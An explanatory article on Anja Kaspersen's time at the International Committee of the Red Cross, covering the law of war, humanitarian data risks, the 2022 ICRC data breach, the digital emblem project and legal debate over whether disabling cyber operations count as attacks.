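# Anja Kaspersen at the International Committee of the Red Cross: new technologies and the law of war

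## Kaspersen's post at the Red Cross and the law behind it

Anja Kaspersen is a Norwegian diplomat who joined the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2016 as its head of strategic engagement and new technologies, and left for the United Nations in 2017. The ICRC is a neutral organisation in Geneva, meaning that it takes no side in a conflict. It assists victims of armed conflict and promotes the law that protects them. Its staff visit prisoners of war, trace missing relatives and bring food and medicine across front lines, which they can do only while the warring parties believe the ICRC is neutral. Kaspersen's job concerned how digital technology was affecting both the ICRC's work and war itself.

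The ICRC's interest in weapons comes from its mandate. The Statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which governments and the Movement adopted together in 1986, give it the task of clarifying international humanitarian law (IHL) and, if necessary, preparing its development. Only states can make law, but the ICRC can bring government experts together, publish its reading of the rules and propose new ones. It does this for software as well as for conventional weapons such as shells. The Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross*, a profile of the organisation's digital work, repeats the ICRC's view that any new technology of warfare must be usable within the existing rules.

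The ICRC also has a practical interest in new technologies. In its paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), it paired the need to understand how they affect people in war with the need to design humanitarian responses. An aid organisation that registers refugees on tablets has a stake in computer security even if it employs no weapons lawyers.

### The rules

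IHL is the law that limits the conduct of war and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in it. Most of its written rules are in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and customary rules bind states that have not joined every treaty. The same limits bind both sides, regardless of who was right to go to war. They also apply whatever the means of attack. Recommendations on digital threats in the ICRC casebook start from the premise that a belligerent's right to harm its enemy by digital means has limits.

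Three rules govern attacks. Distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not the block of flats across the road. Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, so a commander may not flatten a crowded market to kill one sentry. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Compliance depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

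Precautions make the other two rules workable. Before and during an attack, those who plan it must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. For example, if a pilot has been told that a building is a headquarters but sees children filing out of it, the pilot must break off the attack.

The legal review of new weapons comes much earlier, before anyone has chosen a target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A defence ministry that wants to buy a drone able to choose its own targets must therefore first ask whether the drone can tell a soldier from a farmer. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and no outside body checks them. The United States has never ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons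 under its own military directives.

The Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, holds that where no treaty covers a case, people remain under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. A government could not defend a new weapon merely by pointing out that no treaty mentions it. Lawyers disagree about how much further the clause goes. Some think that public revulsion can itself count against a weapon, while others take the clause as a reminder that customary law continues to apply. The dispute matters for autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, because much of the unease about them is moral and does not depend on how accurately they shoot.

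### The post and its dates

Kaspersen came to the International Committee of the Red Cross from security policy. She had been a diplomat for the Norwegian government, worked for the UN on peacekeeping, and directed the UN programme at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. In 2014 she joined the World Economic Forum, which is based in Geneva and best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. By early 2015 she was its head of geopolitics and international security, as listed in an article on strategic foresight (van der Elst and Kaspersen, 2015).

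She was already working on the security risks of new technology there. In *The dark side of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Eide and Kaspersen (2015) argued that technology would change faster than states could negotiate treaties, and called for a standing forum where governments, companies and others could discuss the consequences. She therefore favoured involving industry before she held a post at the ICRC. Espen Barth Eide, her co-author, was then on the Forum's managing board.

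Her biographies date the ICRC post only by year. *Anja Kaspersen*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for a Geneva summit in June 2017, lists her in the job "since 2016". *Anja Kaspersen*, a biography from the Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), a conference in Lausanne, lists her at the UN "since 2017", as director of the Geneva branch of the Office for Disarmament Affairs and deputy secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament. The earliest exact date for her in the ICRC post is 5 December 2016, when she signed *The digital transformation of the humanitarian sector* (2016) on the ICRC's blog with her new title. The latest is 9 June 2017, the last day of the summit. She therefore held the post for at least six months and less than two years.

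The Forum's website does not narrow this range. It labels her a "former" head of geopolitics and international security on Kaspersen's *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race* (2016), published in June, and on the November article by Kaspersen, Eide and Shetler-Jones (2016), *10 trends for the future of warfare*. But the November page also lists Eide as Norway's foreign minister, an office he did not hold in 2016. The site evidently puts later job titles on old articles, so the word "former" does not show where she worked in June or November of that year.

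AMLD lists her duties as digital transformation, innovation, cyber and data security, and artificial intelligence. A more recent profile, the World Economic Forum's *Anja Kaspersen*, says she led efforts to help the ICRC understand how emerging technologies, cyber capabilities and AI affected its humanitarian mandate. Both are short biographies from after she left the ICRC, of the kind that speakers usually supply themselves, and neither describes a budget, a staff or a decision.

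Kaspersen shared at least one of these duties with Charlotte Lindsey-Curtet, her co-author on the December article, who had been the ICRC's director of communication and information management since July 2010. According to the World Economic Forum's *Charlotte Lindsey-Curtet*, she was responsible for information technology, archives and data protection, and led the organisation's digital transformation. So Kaspersen probably handled the external work, though the biographies do not establish who reported to whom.

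The two organisations already had ties when Kaspersen moved from the Forum to the ICRC. Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president, joined the Forum's board of trustees in November 2014. In 2016 ICRC representatives attended Forum meetings in Davos, Tianjin and Dubai, as well as regional summits. The holder of Lindsey-Curtet's post had a seat on the Forum's council on international security, which discussed the challenges of new technologies. These details come from the ICRC's *Better serving people in need through cooperation with the World Economic Forum*, which also records a formal memorandum between the two in early 2019. The ICRC says there that it works with the Forum to gain access to influential people and companies, get support for field operations, and explain why neutrality matters. It lists no drawbacks, although an organisation that depends on its reputation for neutrality might be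 expected to consider some. The document doesn't mention Kaspersen, so any link between these ties and her appointment is a guess.

### Engagement beside the legal work

The ICRC's own specialists were working on the legal questions before Kaspersen arrived. Kathleen Lawand, head of its arms unit, presented its position on autonomous weapons in London in April 2016, at a meeting of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Most of the audience wanted a ban, but she said the ICRC was not calling for a ban or a moratorium. It wanted states to set limits on autonomy in weapons and to be more open about what they were building. She also said that states had not done enough to implement Article 36, and she welcomed the attention the debate had brought to it. *Autonomous weapons systems*, the ICRC's record of the speech, traces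 the organisation's public concern back to 2011 and dates its then current position paper to December 2015. As far as the dates show, Kaspersen had not yet joined at that point.

Laurent Gisel handled cyber operations for the ICRC. He spoke for the organisation on a public panel in Geneva on 22 May 2014, which the ICRC's *Internet in bello* (2014) announced as an overview of how the rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to operations against computers. The author note to Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2022), *Twenty years on*, describes him as senior legal adviser, leader of the cyber team and responsible for the file on the conduct of hostilities from 2013 to 2020, a period that covers all of Kaspersen's time at the ICRC. The "cyber and data security" listed in her biography may refer to protecting the ICRC's own systems, to the wider policy debate, or to both. It is not enough to show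 that she decided how the ICRC interpreted the law, and no public text ties her to a legal position on cyber operations or autonomous weapons.

Her remarks at the 2017 summit show most clearly what "strategic engagement" meant in practice. In the captions to one session, ITU's *Approaches by Governments, Industries, and Other Stakeholders* (2017), she counted herself among "policy people" who know roughly where they want to go but lack the technical language to ask for it, and who grow resistant because they fear looking foolish. She described a conversation familiar to aid agencies, in which a company asks what the agency needs, the agency asks what the company has, and both leave dissatisfied. She recommended that the agency explain clearly, within thirty seconds, what it wants and what it offers in return. She added that the ICRC had greatly widened its circle of partners in recent years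 to include some it would not have considered before.

In the same session, Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, said that Kaspersen had organised a meeting at the Red Cross that morning, where participants discussed problems that AI might help with. Rossi singled out the search for relatives separated by war. Kaspersen's role here was to find people with a technique and bring them a humanitarian problem. This takes different skills from Lawand's or Gisel's work, and it produces contacts and projects rather than legal argument. The captioners warn that their text may not be fully verbatim, so Kaspersen's general meaning is safer to rely on than her exact words. The text contains slips, such as having her call the ICRC 103 years old, when the organisation dates from 1863.

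### What she wrote and where she spoke

The public record from around these months is short. The summit sessions below follow the programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017).

- June 2016: an article on the AI arms race on the Forum's website, by Kaspersen alone, under the Forum label; it may predate the ICRC post.
- November 2016: an article on the future of warfare on the Forum's website, by Kaspersen and colleagues, with Eide and Philip Shetler-Jones as co-authors, under the Forum label.
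- 5 December 2016: an article on digital change in humanitarian work on the ICRC blog, with Lindsey-Curtet; both sign with their ICRC titles.
- Undated: *Digitally transforming the humanitarian industry*, a Forum item under Kaspersen's name that appears on Lindsey-Curtet's profile; probably a version of the December article.
- 7 June 2017: co-moderator, with Nicholas Davis of the Forum, of a plenary on a roadmap for AI; ICRC title.
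- 8 June 2017: panellist in a session on AI and prosperity under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; ICRC title.
- 9 June 2017, morning: moderator of a plenary on poverty reduction and capacity building; ICRC title.
- 9 June 2017, afternoon: panellist in the session with Rossi, under Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee; ICRC title.

A programme shows only what the organisers planned, but there is other evidence for two of the four sessions. A press report, Synced's *Scientists and stakeholders in Geneva for good artificial intelligence* (2017), names her as co-moderator of the first under her ICRC title, and the captions confirm the last. Her author page on the ICRC's blog, the ICRC's *Anja Kaspersen*, lists only the December post.

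These items differ in authority. The November article quotes a remark that an American general made in October 2016, so Kaspersen may well have been at the ICRC, or on her way there, when she and her co-authors finished it. Even so, its views on war and technology are those of three people with a Forum background, and it is not an ICRC statement. It grew out of a Forum project and conversations at Forum events in 2015 and 2016, the Forum's site attributes the views to the author alone, and the article does not mention the ICRC.

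The December article is more closely tied to the ICRC, which published it under the names of two of its officials. It is still an opinion piece on a blog, and it mentions adopted policy only in a closing note about the organisation's rules on personal data. Its wording does overlap with an official ICRC text, however. One sentence, on how much easier it will become to collect and analyse data about where refugees are going, appears almost word for word in *New horizons in humanitarian diplomacy*. That text is undated, so either could have borrowed from the other.

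At the summit Kaspersen herself distinguished her own views from the ICRC's, sometimes in the middle of an answer. Asked about practical cooperation on AI, she objected to the old division between developed and developing countries and said she was not speaking for the ICRC on this point. A few sentences later she said she was returning to the ICRC's perspective, and spoke of its duty to ask at every step whether a new digital tool creates new vulnerabilities for the people the organisation protects.

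## Humanitarian data, connected refugees and misinformation

An aid agency has to collect information about the people it helps, including who they are, where they sleep, what treatment they have had and often their fingerprints. This humanitarian data would also be useful to anyone hunting them. In December 2016 Kaspersen and her colleague Charlotte Lindsey-Curtet argued on the ICRC's blog that agencies should adopt digital technology much faster and also take much better care of this data. The two demands are in tension, and they don't fully explain how to meet both. They signed the article jointly, so it is unclear who contributed which idea.

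### The taxi company and the refugee's phone

Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet thought technology could disrupt humanitarian relief just as it had disrupted taxis and music. They began with Uber. Once passengers could see ratings of individual drivers, the taxi company's name stopped being a selling point, and its offices and telephone system became costs that an app could avoid. Passengers got lower prices, but the change was a disaster for taxi companies. Some established firms had tried to "self-disrupt" by working out how technology might undercut them and changing before it did. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet urged aid agencies to do the same, in partnership with outside innovators.

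The change they had in mind begins with the "connected beneficiary", their term for an aid recipient who is online, usually by smartphone. People with only moments to flee will probably take their phones, which they use to find relatives, follow the news and plan a route. They put ownership among young Syrians at seven in ten. An agency could learn from these phones where people were heading and send back advice about their options. Other innovations might bypass the agency's staff altogether. On an online direct-giving platform, a refugee would prove her identity, describe her needs and receive money from an individual donor, and drones might drop supplies. Agencies that pride themselves on always having workers beside the people they help could then seem as outdated to donors as the old taxi firms.

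The comparison with Uber fits aid poorly because the donor pays and the refugee receives. A taxi passenger pays, rates the driver and can choose another, but a refugee often has only one agency within reach. Competition would therefore push agencies towards whatever pleases donors. Direct giving is also hard to reconcile with impartiality, the principle that aid goes first to the most urgent cases. A donor scrolling through profiles may well prefer a family that writes good English, and will never see a family without a phone. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet do not discuss this, though they wanted agencies with a history that people trust to adopt nimbler methods, not an Uber to replace the Red Cross.

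### Three ways for data to do harm

They warned that a data breach could be a matter of life and death for refugees, whereas victims in a peaceful country usually lose money or privacy. They illustrated this with three invented scenarios and referred readers to a 2013 report by the campaign group Privacy International for real cases.

The first concerns a refugee's own apps. She has belonged for years to a group that a new government persecutes, and her phone has recorded where she went and with whom. After she escapes, strangers obtain the record, identify her relatives and contacts, and threaten them as well as her. This can happen without any mistake by an aid agency, because the data is held by app companies that the agency's rules don't cover. It would not happen if the companies kept less data or refused to hand it over. An agency can warn people about what their phones reveal and avoid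 asking them to install another app that tracks their location.

A hungry man reaches a camp, where the aid agency itself collects iris and fingerprint scans that he must agree to before he can eat. Years later he lives in a country that passes a law claiming jurisdiction over the data the agency stores in the cloud. The security services can now take his fingerprint and use it to find his ethnicity, immigration status, movements and finances, and they may arrest him. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet concede that a state may have understandable reasons, such as counter-terrorism, and that the arrest may be legitimate. But they object that people who expect this will stay away from aid, and that the agency, willingly or not, becomes part of the policing.

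The agency could break that chain by checking the fingerprint against a card that the man keeps and storing no copy, so that a state would have nothing to seize. Alternatively, the law could protect the data that the agency does store. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet quote a resolution by the world's data protection commissioners, which warns that organisations without legal privileges and immunities may come under pressure to hand data over. International organisations often have such immunities, but small charities usually don't.

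In the last scenario, an aid worker visits someone in need, unaware that a hacker has broken into his phone or that somebody is analysing its metadata, the record of when and where it connected. The next day a drone strike destroys the house, and local people turn on the agency, which they no longer see as neutral. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet don't state what led to the strike, so readers, like the neighbours, can only infer it. Devidal (2024), in *Lost in digital translation*, recalls a former CIA director's remark that security agencies kill people on the basis of metadata, but admits that it is virtually impossible to know whether anyone has used humanitarian data this way. Leaving the phone behind would be a simple way to prevent this, though the worker could then not call for help. The attacker also has a duty, because a visit from an aid worker does not make a home a military objective.

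Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet's own remedies were more general. They wanted discussion of global standards for collecting, sharing and storing data in a crisis, and "zero-tolerance" for attempts to break into agencies' systems. They did not say who would enforce either.

### Misinformation and the loss of neutrality

Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet thought agencies also underrated propaganda. The parties to a war compete over how others see it, and by 2016 they could use commercial agents and chatbots to spread messages that looked like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. An agency might run an online platform where citizens report what they see around them, so that it can learn where help is needed and collect evidence of abuses. An intruder could hack the platform, or build a convincing imitation, and fill it with false reports about who is attacking whom. Readers would trust the reports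 because they trust the agency. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet believed that a successful hack could change the course of a conflict. That may be too strong where both armies can watch the ground with drones, but a hack could certainly send an aid convoy to the wrong town.

Misinformation can also directly target an agency's reputation. A Red Cross lorry can cross a front line because the soldiers at each checkpoint believe that it carries medicine and that its crew favours nobody. If a rumour, true or false, convinces one commander that the crew reports his positions to the enemy, he may turn the lorry back, or his men may open fire. The agency then has to pull out, and the people beyond the checkpoint get no medicine. Data leaks make this worse, because after one real leak has led to arrests, the next false accusation sounds plausible.

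Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet saw recent attacks on medical convoys as a sign that a reputation for neutrality no longer guaranteed protection, and complained that few people were rehearsing responses. Later sources offer little support for this part of the article. Joelle Rizk, a digital risks adviser at the ICRC, said in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* (2025) that harmful information activities may be targeting humanitarian organisations, but she gave no example.

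### Two incentives and the breach of 2022

Security was weak partly because aid workers in an emergency have little time for it and share data on trust. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet also blamed two incentives. Donors want efficiency and do not press agencies to invest in protecting data. Agencies, like any business with a reputation to protect, have a reason not to admit that they have been hacked. This secrecy makes the first problem worse, since donors who never hear of breaches see little reason to pay for preventing them.

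Just over five years later it happened to the ICRC, which announced on 19 January 2022 that intruders had reached personal data on more than 515,000 people. The data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, and the people affected included missing people and their families, and people in detention. The ICRC had to shut down its systems, including the servers that supported Restoring Family Links, the programme that traces relatives separated by war, disaster or migration. According to the announcement, *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022), the programme had been reuniting an average of 12 missing people with their families every day.

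The ICRC (2022) gave a fuller account in *Cyber attack on ICRC*. The intruders entered on 9 November 2021 through a critical flaw in an authentication module, which the ICRC had failed to patch in time. They then posed as legitimate users or administrators, which allowed them to access the data even though it was encrypted. The ICRC confirmed the intrusion on 18 January 2022, 70 days after it began, thanks to new detection software it was installing as part of a planned upgrade. It presumed that the intruders had copied the data. As of June 2022, it knew of no publication or sale of the data, had received no ransom demand and could not identify the attacker.

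The episode supports the general warning better than any of the scenarios. The agency held the data, as in the story of the fingerprints, but the people who obtained it did not use legal means, and legal immunity does not stop someone from breaking into an unpatched server. Collecting or keeping less data would have helped only up to a point, because a tracing service needs a name and some idea of where to look to find a missing person.

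The ICRC resisted the incentive to hide breaches better than the article predicted. It went public a day after confirming the intrusion, later admitted that it had missed a patch, and sent teams to remote communities to tell people in person. It would have struggled to keep the breach quiet among 60 national societies, but it could have said far less. The ICRC's account doesn't mention donors. It describes a large organisation that installs tens of thousands of patches a year and missed an important one.

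The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) looks more like the agencies that Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet described. In May 2026 intruders gained access to the names, identity and mobile numbers, and locations of about 600,000 households in Gaza. ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026) notes that more than two million people had submitted their details to the WFP's self-registration app, which the agency credits with reducing red tape and response times. These people were connected beneficiaries in the 2016 sense. The African Mirror's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* reports that the WFP told those affected 17 days after the attack. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that an outside expert had warned the agency of weaknesses in the app two days before the breach.

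The ICRC had a framework for protecting personal data by the time of the 2016 article. It later published a data protection handbook for the whole sector and, with Privacy International, a study of the metadata problem. Its technology strategy, which it has published in summary, also ties choices about data storage, open-source software and AI to neutrality, independence and impartiality. An agency that takes this seriously has to ask which government could compel its cloud provider to open the files, which is the question in the fingerprint scenario. The ICRC already had its data protection framework in 2021, when it failed to install the patch.

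### The digital emblem

The ICRC's other response is aimed at attackers. A pilot can see from a red cross on a hospital's roof that the law protects the building, but the hospital's server has no equivalent sign for hackers. Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem for this purpose. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* identifies the chosen design as the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), a cryptographic certificate that is attached to a system and can be found and verified by other computers. At the 2025 session, the ICRC's technical lead, Mauro Vignati, explained that the certificates would be public, so that anyone could spot a military network misusing one, and that an organisation could remove its emblem if showing it became dangerous. Developers of malware that runs without human intervention would have to program it to look for the emblem.

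By late 2026 the emblem was still a prototype. The ICRC presented it on 9 July at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, and opened a second phase of testing that will take several years, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026). Technical standards are also moving slowly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's common standards, set up a group on digital emblems in 2025. The IETF required the group to finish a list of uses and requirements, then an architecture, then a technical protocol. The list was due for final comments in November 2025, but Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, were still revising it in July 2026. A technical report in the ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* project is due in January 2028. States must also write the emblem into law, either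 by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. The project gained useful publicity in November when, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026), the organisers of an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, selected it as an outstanding case, but the selection does not bind any state.

Stéphane Duguin, who runs a Geneva foundation that works on cyberattacks, told Swissinfo that the emblem was a good way to reduce targeted attacks in conflicts. The 2022 breach gives some reason to doubt this, because the intruders had written code for those particular servers and so very probably already knew whose they were. The emblem should do more against mistakes and spillover, such as when an operator attacks one network and accidentally damages a hospital's. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, a statement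 of support from one of the project's partners, says the emblem creates no new legal protection and does not replace cybersecurity. Swissinfo lists the emblem's users as the ICRC, the national societies, and military and civilian health services, but not the WFP.

The project also assumes that attackers will spare an organisation they recognise as neutral, which Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet had begun to doubt. Laurent Gisel, who now heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, defended the assumption by citing the red cross emblem. When states adopted it in 1864, he told Swissinfo, some might have feared that it would draw fire to ambulances, but the opposite happened. However, an army that shelled a marked ambulance could expect to be identified, while the ICRC still could not name the attacker more than five months after announcing the 2022 breach.

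### Devidal's case against self-disruption

Pierrick Devidal, a senior policy adviser at the ICRC writing in a personal capacity, argues against the technology industry's motto "innovate or die", the reasoning behind the Uber comparison. He thinks agencies afraid of falling behind have begun to ask how humanitarian needs can help them keep up with technology, when they should ask whether technology relieves suffering, and that this makes the principles of humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence an afterthought. He credits digital tools with faster aid, cheaper cash transfers and remote medical advice, and does not want agencies to give them up, but he wants the principles to come first when agencies decide which tools to use.

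The 2016 article anticipates almost all of Devidal's warnings about data. States may repurpose it, attackers may combine harmless-looking details to locate people, and a breach can hurt those whom the agency exists to protect. The article also comes close to his view on consent. Devidal objects to a "data-for-aid bargain" in which people hand over personal information because they have no real alternative, as when a man must give his fingerprints before he eats. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet did not draw that conclusion. They wrote that many beneficiaries did not yet appreciate the risks of being online, which makes the problem one of awareness, although people who understand the risks may still have no other way to get aid.

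The article addresses exclusion in a single clause, conceding that not everyone has a smartphone yet. Devidal puts the number of people without internet access in 2023 at 2.7 billion, with women, disabled people and rural communities more likely to be among them. An agency that judges need from digital traces will undercount these people, and so fail to be impartial without realizing it. He adds that biased algorithms can distort an assessment in ways that staff can neither see nor explain. The article doesn't discuss this bias, or consider that agencies and donors get the savings while the people who supply the data bear most of the risk.

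Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet differ most sharply from Devidal on physical presence. They imagined donors coming to see staff on the ground as an outdated expense, although they also worried that agencies would run down their physical capacity and then lose their connections. Devidal sees physical presence as part of the principle of humanity, because respecting a person's dignity takes someone who can listen. In 2016 chatbots appeared in the discussion only as tools of propaganda, but by 2024 Devidal was criticising agencies for using them to talk to people in need.

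Devidal is right that self-disruption is a poor guide for an aid agency. An agency that guesses wrong may expose people who never agreed to the experiment, whereas a taxi firm loses money. Kaspersen herself said at the 2017 summit that the ICRC must ask at every step whether a digital tool creates new vulnerabilities, which is closer to his position than to the Uber comparison. Devidal also asks whether agencies should keep increasing their reliance on systems they cannot control, a question absent from the 2016 article. The people whose data the ICRC lost in 2022 gave a partial answer, as the ICRC reported that most of those it had informed by that June wanted it to keep looking for their relatives.

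## Cyber operations and attacks on civilian infrastructure

A cyber operation uses data to act on or through a computer system. An army may be able to use one to switch off a distant power station that its bombers cannot reach. Kaspersen wrote about this danger in November 2016, with Eide and Shetler-Jones, as a threat to stability between states, and in December, with Lindsey-Curtet, as a threat to relief work. Governments and lawyers still dispute the points of law that decide whether such an operation is legal, and she does not argue them in either article.

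### Hidden weapons and early strikes

A cyber weapon often depends on a flaw in the enemy's software that the enemy has not noticed. Kaspersen and colleagues pointed out that using the weapon reveals the flaw. The victim then repairs it, and the attacker has to find another. A state can display a missile at a parade and still use it later, but it cannot easily demonstrate a cyber weapon without losing the ability to use it. Its rivals therefore have to guess how strong it is, and a bad guess can lead them into a conflict they would otherwise have avoided.

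Uncertainty about who is ahead also tempts states to act early. A government that leads in a fast-moving field such as cyber or AI, but doubts that the lead will last, may use its advantage before a rival catches up. Kaspersen and her co-authors added that constant high alert makes war by mistake more likely, because one side overrates its own strength or the threat from the other. A state with one good way into an enemy's power grid may hurry to use it before somebody fixes the flaw, but it may instead save it for years for a more important war.

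They also worried about surprise attacks. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after a first blow, and they imagined swarms of undersea drones hunting down the submarines meant to do so. They thought cyberattacks on banks, power stations and government institutions had already shown that an attacker could hit distant infrastructure without early warning, so a "knockout blow" might seem possible again. Later experience bears out their concern about infrastructure, but not the idea that a single blow could win a war. According to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper on information and communication technologies (ICTs), cyber operations in recent wars have cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted banking, transport and water supply.

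The victim of a cyber operation often cannot prove who carried it out, so states can use proxies, such as criminal gangs or volunteer hackers, and deny involvement. Kaspersen and her co-authors thought this made conflicts more likely to escalate. They did not explain how, but a victim might retaliate against the wrong country, or an attacker who expects to escape blame might take risks it would not take openly. But doubt could also restrain a government that fears retaliating against the wrong target. The use of proxies continues. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of UN talks in July 2026 by the UN's disarmament research institute, records states' complaints about proxies and plausible deniability.

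### Sony and the move from states to companies

In 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures Entertainment, allegedly because one of its films had offended North Korea. Kaspersen and her co-authors wrote that if someone had burned down the studio's warehouse over a film, people would have expected the police to step in. With the hack, it was unclear whether the state or the company should have prevented it, what a suitable response would be, and when an attack on a private firm becomes an act of war.

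They thought responsibility was gradually moving to companies. A bank's security chief, for example, has to protect customers' money from cyber thieves, even those working for a foreign government. They drew on the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that citizens owe the state loyalty in return for protection, and feared that people who lost confidence in that protection would feel less obliged to be loyal. They also asked whether international law should let companies use proportionate force to defend themselves in cyber conflict, but left the question open.

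IHL applies only in armed conflict, so it did not cover the Sony hack, which was not part of any fighting. In a war, relying on companies can put civilians at risk because the same firms often supply cloud storage and communications to both an army and the population around it. If an enemy can lawfully attack a data centre because soldiers use it, a hospital that rents space there may also go offline.

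### The cable and the relief agency

On the ICRC's blog, Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet considered how this kind of dependence could affect aid. They imagined a warring party taking down the fibre-optic cables or GPS satellites behind its enemy's communications. They asked what would happen to relief if the outage were widespread and prolonged, particularly once agencies relied on digital links and had stopped investing in simpler physical methods. An agency that pays people through their phones, for instance, could not pay them, and might no longer have staff who know how to hand out cash. They had "no easy answers". Agencies can't easily avoid using the cables, which carry more than 99 per cent of the world's data traffic according to the ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026).

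Suppose a coastal country depends on one undersea cable, which carries orders to its army, patient records to its hospitals and messages between aid workers. Hackers from an enemy's armed forces break into the control system at the landing station, where the cable comes ashore, and switch off the equipment that sends light through it. The cable carries no traffic for two weeks, although nothing is physically damaged.

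If the two countries are already fighting and the operation is connected to the fighting, IHL applies. If the outage is the first hostile act, IHL applies only if the outage itself starts an international armed conflict, which requires one state to resort to armed force against another. In *Cyber Warfare*, an undated ICRC interview, ICRC legal adviser Tilman Rodenhäuser explains that it remains unclear when a cyber operation without physical damage reaches that point. If the hackers were proxies, the victim would first have to show that a state was behind them. Outside armed conflict, other international law still applies, including the UN Charter, but the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not.

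### Whether switching something off is an attack

Even if the countries are at war, most of the detailed rules apply only to an "attack", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as an "act of violence against the adversary". Bombing the landing station would plainly be an attack, but governments disagree about whether a command that merely turns the station off is one. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UNIDIR study (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), found that 24 states had mentioned the notion of attack in their published positions on cyber operations. Six required physical harm or something comparable to it, 12 took a broader view, and six left the matter open. Most governments have not given a view.

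The argument for the narrow reading starts from the word "violence", which lawyers have traditionally taken to mean death, injury or physical damage. Israel is the clearest example of a state that reads it this way. It counts a loss of function as an attack only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it, as when cutting the power at a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. In practice, armies have also long jammed each other's radios without lawyers calling it an attack, and if the definition covered every interruption, a few hours without email could count as one. States that accepted the treaty in 1977 agreed to limits on violence, so a state can fairly question whether those limits should now cover interference that hurts nobody.

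Those who favour the broad reading reply that civilians lose a service whether someone bombs it or switches it off. France and Costa Rica consider an operation an attack if it stops the targeted system from providing the service for which it was installed, even if the loss is temporary and reversible. The ICRC also counts disabling an object as an attack. Zhou (2026), writing for the organisation in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, argued that an overly narrow definition is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. The treaty's definition of a military objective supports the broad reading because it refers to an object's "neutralization" as well as its destruction or capture, which suggests that the drafters had more than physical damage in mind.

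The broad view is more persuasive for a power grid or a hospital network, but its supporters still have to say how much disruption counts as an attack. The two-week outage is an attack under the French and Costa Rican test, while under the Israeli test switching off the cable is not an attack in itself. It might still become one because of its effect on hospitals, since even the narrow view covers operations that the attacker can reasonably expect to kill people. If doctors on the coast can't open patient records or call ambulances without the cable, deaths are foreseeable. Both definitions can therefore lead to the same result here. The dispute matters most where an outage ruins businesses or stops pension payments without physically hurting anyone.

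Some duties remain even if a disruption does not legally count as an attack. Rodenhäuser (2025), in *International humanitarian law and connectivity disruptions during armed conflict*, lists military necessity, the basic rule of distinction and the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. A belligerent may not cut communications solely to harm the population, or aim the disruption at a system dedicated to medical care. But the ban on disproportionate attacks would not apply, nor would most of the accompanying precautions.

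### The target and the harm to civilians

If the outage is an attack, the cable must be a military objective, which means that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Carrying the army's orders may satisfy the first condition, but the second needs more evidence. As Rodenhäuser notes, armies usually keep several channels open so that one failure does not cut off their communications. If the orders go out by radio or satellite instead, the attacker may gain very little. The attacker must also assess this particular cable and cannot treat the whole internet as a target just because soldiers use it.

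A cable can qualify as a military objective even though civilians use it too. Losses to those civilian users, including hospitals and aid agencies, then count under proportionality. According to the ICRC's working paper, an attacker must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects, direct and indirect. A patient's death therefore counts if it happens because nobody could call an ambulance, even if the hackers never touched the hospital. Rodenhäuser asks how long the disruption will last, how far it will reach, whether civilians will have another channel and what will happen to the services they need. A disruption that leaves a whole coast without an alternative for two weeks weighs much more than one that affects a single district for an hour.

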